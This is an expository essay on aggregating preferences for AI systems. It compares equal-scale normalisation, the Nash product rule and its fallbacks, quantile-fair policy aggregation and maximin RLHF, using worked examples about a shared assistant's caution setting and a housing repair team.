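The result depends just as much on the assumption about the zealots' own fears. If they dreaded the catastrophe as much as anyone, it would stretch their scale too, and their total gain would be about 0.02 against a loss of 2. Most people who wish others harm presumably also care about their own pain and their own families, so such single-minded groups may be rare. But the rule uses only the utilities it is given, so ten people who pretended to care about nothing else would have the same influence, just as Chloe got her 8 by pretending that every other setting was equally bad.

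One reply is to exclude such wishes, as Harsanyi did. Armstrong's *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers two ways to do this. Removing every preference about other people would also remove the wish that others have basic human rights, along with most views about how society should work. Removing only hostile preferences keeps these, but wanting high status is hard to separate from wanting others to have low status.

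The designer also has to exclude preferences at the right point in the calculation. Suppose the zealots have one other preference, a hundredth as strong, for naming the main square after their founder. If the designer deletes the wish to punish and then equalises the variances, the rule magnifies the remaining preference until it counts as much in the total as the wish to punish did. Deleting the wish after setting the scale avoids this, but the hostile wish still helps determine how much the zealots' other preferences count.

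Another reply is to give each person a veto over what concerns them. If any of the 990 can veto their own punishment, the AI can't carry it out, whatever the totals are. This reply seems stronger to me because it doesn't require anyone to judge motives, but it does require a boundary on what counts as a person's own concern. The zealots may say that their neighbours' beliefs concern them deeply, and a veto over those beliefs could let them block peace as well. Sen proved in 1970 that even when each person decides only one private matter, everyone may prefer a different outcome to the one that results.

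A veto also leaves the scale distorted for every other decision. Suppose the zealots want a certain lesson taught in schools a tenth as much as they wanted the punishment, and the other 990 people mind it a tenth as much as they minded being punished. On the scale from the last row of the table, the zealots gain 2.1 in total and the others lose 0.2, so the lesson goes ahead even though 99% of people oppose it.

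### A rule of fairness

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three things a designer might mean by putting people on a common scale: that their ranges or variances are actually equal, that treating them as equal is fair even if they aren't, or that no true comparison exists and people need an agreed scale to reach a compromise. They don't endorse any of the three, and they disagree among themselves about whether giving people an equal say is relevant to true comparisons.

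The first reading is hard to defend. Extending the dial to 30 didn't make Ana care less about being interrupted at a setting of 5, but it reduced the weight given to her complaint. A measure of her welfare shouldn't change when a manufacturer adds settings that nobody will use. A forum summary of Daniel Hausman's 1995 essay *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* also stresses that comparing how well people's preferences are satisfied is not the same as comparing how well off they are.

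Caradonna and Raines (2026) show in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* that Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the rule of multiplying people's gains can all be written as plain sums, each with a different common unit. The mathematics doesn't single out one of these units, so choosing between them requires further economic or ethical grounds.

Equal say is easier to defend as a rule of fairness. It stops a utility monster from taking everything, and it can correct for a scale that favours the rich. Peitler and Schlag give the example of a monopolist who would charge students $20 and adults $35, or $30 to everyone if the law required a single price. The single price gains adults $18,750 and costs students $7,500, so it is better when benefits are summed in dollars. They instead measure each group's benefit as a share of what it would get if the product were sold at cost, which is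 zero in this example. The single price lowers the students' share from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' share from 0.25 to 0.33, so separate prices are better by this measure if the groups are equally large.

Giving everyone's utility the same range or variance can be very unfair to somebody who has much more at stake. Suppose we could measure welfare directly, and a housing office has one repair team. Ben's flat has no heating, and the team could raise his welfare from 0 to 50. Ana's flat needs paint, and the team could raise hers from 48 to 50. If these are the only outcomes the office can affect, equal range and equal variance both count his 50 units and her 2 as the same gain, so neither gives the office a reason to choose Ben over Ana. Including outcomes in which Ana loses her heating too could help, but the office would be adding them because it already believed that a cold flat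 is worse than a shabby one, for her as well as for him.

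## Methods that avoid comparing people

Equal range and equal variance put people on a common scale that may have little to do with their welfare. One could instead look for a rule that needs no common scale.

### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

The best-known candidate starts from a fallback outcome, which is what happens if people reach no agreement. A person's gain from an outcome is how much better it is than the fallback, on that person's own numbers. The rule considers only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than the fallback, and picks the one with the largest product of gains:

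(u₁(x) − u₁(fallback)) · (u₂(x) − u₂(fallback)) · … · (uₙ(x) − uₙ(fallback))

John Nash derived this rule in 1950 for two people bargaining. It is the only rule that never selects an outcome when another would be better for both, treats people in identical positions alike, gives the same result whatever scale is used for each person's utility, and selects the same outcome when options it didn't select are removed. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura extended it to whole societies, using as the fallback an outcome that everyone would consider among the worst imaginable.

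Two lines prove that rescaling one person's utilities changes nothing:

1. If we add a constant to all of Ana's utilities, it cancels when we subtract her utility for the fallback.
2. If we multiply them all by *k*, the product for every outcome becomes *k* times as large, so the largest product is still the largest.

*FairFRESH* (2026), a paper on recommending food to households, gives an example in which the sum fails this test. Two people get one food each. The first person values the first food at 0.1 and the second at 0.3, and the second person values them at 0.2 and 0.5. The sum is higher when the first person gets the first food (0.6 against 0.5). If we double that person's numbers, the sum is higher when they get the second food (0.8 against 0.7). In both cases, the product is higher when the first person gets the second food (0.06 against 0.05, then 0.12 against 0.10).

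Maximising the product of people's gains is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of those gains, so a 1% increase in Ana's gain counts as much as a 1% increase in Ben's, whatever units their utilities are in.

### How the fallback decides the outcome

For the shared caution setting, a person's gain is the fall in their dissatisfaction. The table applies the product rule with six different fallbacks:

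| Fallback | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Chloe's gain | Chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A setting of 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | **2** |
| A setting of 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | **8** |
| Each person's worst setting, on a dial up to 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 | **5** |
| Each person's worst setting, on a dial up to 30 | 66 | 22 | 22 | **8** |
| No assistant | 11.9 | 19.4 | 13.4 | **4.7** |
| No assistant, but Chloe has another one | 8.3 | 19.1 | 4.8 | **5.9** |

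With a fallback of 0, Ana is already close to what she wants, so she has little to gain from an agreement. She would rather have no agreement than any setting above about 2.7, so the others have to accept her target. With a fallback of 10, Chloe is in that position. Tripling anyone's numbers no longer changes the result, but the result now depends on the fallback, as it did before on the scale.

The product rule even implies an exchange rate. Near the chosen setting, it weights a unit of each person's welfare in inverse proportion to that person's gain. One of Ana's original units therefore counts twice as much as one of Ben's if the fallback is 0, and a third as much if the fallback is 10.

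Some designers give each person a separate fallback, such as their worst option or, as in *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026), the average of all their options. This avoids predicting what would happen without an agreement, but it makes the result depend on which options are listed. For example, extending the dial to 30 moves the choice from 5 to 8, as it did under equal range.

In the last two rows of the table, the three colleagues would have no assistant if they did not agree, an outcome each of them rates at 20 on their own scale of dissatisfaction. If Chloe can use a different assistant that she rates at 9, the shared setting moves towards her target because she needs the agreement less. The rule therefore removes one reason to exaggerate but creates another, since she could also gain by pretending to have an alternative.

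Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, don't regard the fallback as a significant assumption, because a designer who can estimate how much people like each proposal can also estimate how much they like the fallback. This is reasonable as a point about measurement, but the designer must first decide which event counts as the fallback. For the caution setting, that decision can move the result from 2 to 8.

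The rule also doesn't help if somebody can't gain. Suppose the office already uses a setting of 5 and will keep it unless everyone agrees to a change. Ben already has exactly what he wants, so he would reject any other setting and the office stays at 5. *GTAlign* (2025) deliberately uses the fact that a product is zero whenever one factor is zero. It trains language-model assistants on the square root of the product of a user score and a model score, so the reward is zero if either score is zero. This is a useful safeguard with two parties, but in a group of a million it can give one person a veto.

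The product rule doesn't solve the housing office's problem either. Suppose the repair team stays at its depot if nobody agrees, and the office can draw lots. If the office sends the team to Ben with probability *p*, his expected gain is 50*p* and Ana's is 2(1 − *p*). The product is 100*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Under the rule, the office should therefore toss a fair coin to choose between heating Ben's freezing flat and painting Ana's warm one, even if Ben stood to gain 5,000 instead of 50.

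### What people consider the best compromise

Moore and colleagues also tested which rule people find more reasonable. They asked online participants in the United States to advise a health department choosing among three proposals that affected three groups of equal size. The proposals cut the cost of a medical visit, the wait for an appointment or the travel time, or added years of life. In one scenario, a proposal saved the groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, while another saved each group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

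In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The sum and the product disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 such scenarios, and the researchers drew 18 of these for the survey. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose total area matched the sum, a three-dimensional box whose volume matched the product, or both. Each condition had 102 participants. The table shows what they chose in two of the conditions:

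| | With the bar chart | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the product's proposal | 76% | 54% |
| Chose the sum's proposal | 12% | 17% |
| Chose the remaining proposal | 12% | 29% |
| Chose the shared favourite when both rules agreed | 73% | 42% |

In the two conditions with the box, the product's proposal got 67% and 73%. The bar chart should have favoured the sum's proposal, so the charts don't seem to explain the result. Without a chart, though, only 42% of answers picked the proposal that both rules favoured, when guessing would give 33%. Many participants may have found the numbers hard to work with, even though they had all passed a test that four fifths of applicants failed.

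The study is good evidence that people dislike adding up when it leaves one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence for multiplying. Moore and colleagues also tried a sum with a penalty for inequality. With a penalty weight of 0.2 or 0.3, this rule always agreed with the product in the main scenarios, so we can't tell from participants' choices which of the two they favored. Asking for the "best compromise" may also have encouraged people to give every group something.

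More importantly for an AI system's stakeholders, the scenarios gave all three groups' benefits in the same units, so participants could see that one group would save $1 and another $101. The experiment therefore didn't test the product rule's main advantage, which is that it works when nobody knows how to compare the groups' numbers.

The researchers gave the same scenarios to several language models. When the two rules gave different answers, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when the rules gave the same answer, GPT-4 often failed to choose it. In the main scenarios it beat chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product, although it could do the calculations for both rules correctly when asked. Claude 3 did about as well as GPT-4, and smaller models did worse. All of these models date from early 2024 or before, so their mistakes are weak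 evidence of how current models would judge a compromise.

The choice of rule may not often matter. Moore and colleagues converted three existing datasets into problems of this kind and found that the sum and the product disagreed in 15% of cases in one dataset and in about 1% or less in the other two. They warn that these figures are rough because small changes in the numerical inputs can alter them a lot. They also cite a 2022 project in which Michiel Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to write consensus statements. Bakker's team tried the sum, the product and maximin, and found little difference between them.

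### Ranking policies by the share that each person likes less

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids comparing welfare between people by adapting voting methods such as the Borda count, which combines people's rankings of the options. An AI system could follow far too many policies for anyone to list and rank, so the paper replaces a policy's place in a person's ranking with the share of all feasible policies that the person likes less.

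A person's score for a policy is the share of feasible policies that the person likes less. A policy determines how often the system will be in each situation and take each action there. If we treat these frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, and the feasible points form a many-sided solid. A person's average reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the policies that the person likes less than a given one lie on one side of a flat cut through the solid. The score is the fraction of the solid's volume on that side.

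The caution dial gives a simpler version, in which each person's score is the share of the dial that they like less:

| Setting | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 140% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% | 50% | **200%** | **50%** |
| 8 | 20% | 55% | 100% | 175% | 20% |

Multiplying Chloe's penalties by three leaves her shares unchanged, because her ranking of the settings stays the same. A designer can pick the policy with the highest total share, as the Borda count does, or the one whose lowest share is highest, which Alamdari and colleagues call quantile fairness. A designer can also count how many people rank a policy above some threshold, such as in their top 10%. Alamdari and colleagues also adapt a rule that lets any group veto a percentage of the policies equal to its percentage of the people, so any 60% of the people can veto 60% of the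 policies.

Quantile fairness guarantees that, however many people there are, some policy is at least as good for each of them as 1/e (about 37%) of all policies. The policy at the solid's centre of gravity always achieves this, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The guarantee is modest because the centre of gravity doesn't depend on what anybody wants. The algorithm searches for the policy that maximizes the lowest such share across people, which may be much better.

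No higher guarantee is possible. Suppose there are ten actions, and each of ten people objects to a different one. Any policy spends at least a tenth of its time on some action, and the person who objects to that action may prefer the policy to only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the alternatives. With more people and actions, the figure falls towards 37%.

Fast methods exist for estimating the volumes and finding the fairest policy, but some of the voting rules are much harder to compute. The researchers proved that no fast algorithm can reliably come close to finding the policy that the most people rank first, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They solved problems with 243 situations, six actions and ten people in under ten minutes, after spending up to two hours sampling 500,000 random policies. They say that going beyond thousands of people, situations or actions would require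 better algorithms. A language model has far more possible answers than that.

Their experiments simulated an inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor. Maximising the sum almost ignored one person. Quantile fairness gave nearly equal results, with a Gini index (a measure of inequality, zero when everyone gets the same) of 0.02, compared with 0.44 for the sum and 0.29 for maximin. However, the researchers calculated the index after rescaling everyone's results to the same range. If the random factors had reflected how much people stood to lose, favouring those with large penalties might have been right.

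Counting shares discards all information of that kind. If the housing office can send its team to Ben with any probability *p*, then his share is *p* and Ana's is 1 − *p*. Quantile fairness selects the same coin toss as the product rule, while the Borda version ranks every *p* equally because the shares always total 100%. The shares also depend on which policies are feasible. If the dial goes up to 30, the setting with the highest total moves from 5 to 8, and the setting selected by quantile fairness moves from 5 to 6. Like the Borda count, the method treats 1% of the policies in Ana's ranking as equal to 1% in Ben's.

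A tie-break can also make the scale of people's rewards matter again. Many policies may be equally fair, and the algorithm then picks the one with the highest sum of those rewards.

### Training for the worst-off group

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists both maximin training and Nash learning, the method based on majority preferences, as ways to make the rule for combining people's preferences explicit. Maximin training does this, but it requires more comparison between people than a sum does.

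*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for language models. It sorts labellers into groups by alternately assigning each person to the group whose reward model best fits their choices and refitting the reward models. During training, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this works well. Half of the people value answers A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. All three answers have the same average value, and pooled choices can't distinguish them. But only B gives both halves more than 0, so maximin and multiplying the two rewards both select it.

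Adding 2 to all of the first half's rewards makes them 3, 2.5 and 2, and these rewards fit the same choices equally well. But the second half now has the lower reward for every answer, so maximin switches to C, the second half's favourite. Multiplying the raw rewards also leads to C. The product rule would avoid this by first subtracting each half's reward for a common fallback, but maximin has no such step.

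*MPO* describes maximin as a weighted sum, with weights chosen to make the best achievable total as low as possible. In the example, each half of the population starts with a weight of one half. Adding the constant, which nobody's choices can reveal, reduces the first half's weight to zero, so that half loses all its influence.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested maximin training on Tulu2-7B, a small open model, using GPT-4 to simulate the labellers and judge the answers. When one group of labellers outnumbered the other by ten to one, pooled training beat the original model in 45% to 46% of comparisons judged by the minority's standards. Maximin training won 56% to 60%. But its group rewards came from equally large groups, so a fairer comparison is with pooled training on equal groups, which won 52% to 54%. The test used 50 prompts, so a gap of four percentage points amounts to about two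 answers.

Later work found that the method struggles to protect small minorities, because it has to learn each group's rewards from that group's data alone. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, kept the maximin objective but let groups share what they have in common. They tested both versions on film reviews, where the minority wanted text that was positive as well as short, and on maths problems, where it wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score:

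| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Maths, separate | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | **0.687** | 0.239 | **0.310** |
| 5% | 0.628 | **0.690** | 0.137 | **0.288** |
| 10% | 0.647 | **0.706** | 0.194 | **0.293** |
| 20% | 0.673 | **0.725** | **0.296** | 0.270 |

If the groups' rewards had been known perfectly, the minority would have scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. Sharing helped most when the minority was small, but on maths the original method did better once the minority reached 15%. These experiments also used simulated groups and small models.

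Mukherjee and colleagues also offer a proof that the "worst-off" group is the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most evenly, which usually means the group with the smallest differences between its rewards. In a Bradley–Terry model, small differences can mean noisy choices, so maximin training might favour people who answered carelessly or had no strong view rather than people whom the model serves badly. The result can't hold for every choice of zero point for the rewards, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is lowest without changing how evenly that group's ideal model spreads its answers.

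A designer can stipulate which welfare levels count as equal across groups. *APPA* (2026), for example, scores how well a model suits each group from 0 to 1 and reports the lowest group's score beside the average. The designer has still decided that a score of 0.6, for instance, is equally good for every group.

### Negotiating standards instead

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that stakeholders negotiate standards suited to the role of each kind of AI system, and that these standards replace people's combined preferences as the target. For instance, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. People's choices would still be evidence about what a standard requires in a particular case.

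Part of the argument is that training data often measures the wrong thing. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers may show what users would enjoy, but not whether the model should reproduce them. A negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, most labellers may miss an insult aimed at a small group, so it may be better to ask the people it affects.

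A single system that tried to maximise everyone's satisfaction would also be impractical, because it would need an impossible amount of information and computation, and no developer has an incentive to build an impartial one. Standards are easier to discuss because people can agree on general requirements without settling every detail of how a system works.

Setting caution separately for different kinds of action can make some disagreements smaller. Ana wants little caution when the assistant drafts emails and a lot when it can send them. The three colleagues might agree that it must always ask before doing anything it can't undo, and that each person may choose how often it asks about the rest. That would serve them better than any single level of caution, but it depends on most of the remaining choices affecting only one person. If all three share one queue of tasks, Ana's interruptions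 and Chloe's mistakes still have to be weighed against each other.

The most obvious difficulty is that people may not agree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replies that a system could follow the standards people would accept if they negotiated, or that each party could run its own system where this does little harm to others. But predicting a hypothetical agreement requires a theory of what people would settle for. If the designer uses the product rule to make that prediction, they must again choose a fallback.

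Another difficulty is bargaining power. The proposal requires a fair starting position, or standards that the designer can justify to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Real negotiations may have neither, as when the OPTN board raised the weight on efficiency in lung allocation over the lung committee's unanimous opposition. Whether an objection is reasonable also often depends on whether somebody else has a stronger one. Even under the proposal, one person's severe illness should count for more than another's inconvenience at wearing a mask. People would need to justify such comparisons themselves, since utility theory can't supply them.

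Ana and Ben could probably agree on a rule that the repair team fixes heating before it paints. Ben would argue that a freezing flat is worse to live in than a shabby one, and Ana could accept this without measuring how much worse. But Ben is in the cold while they negotiate, so if the rule depended on who could hold out longer, Ana might get her paint first.
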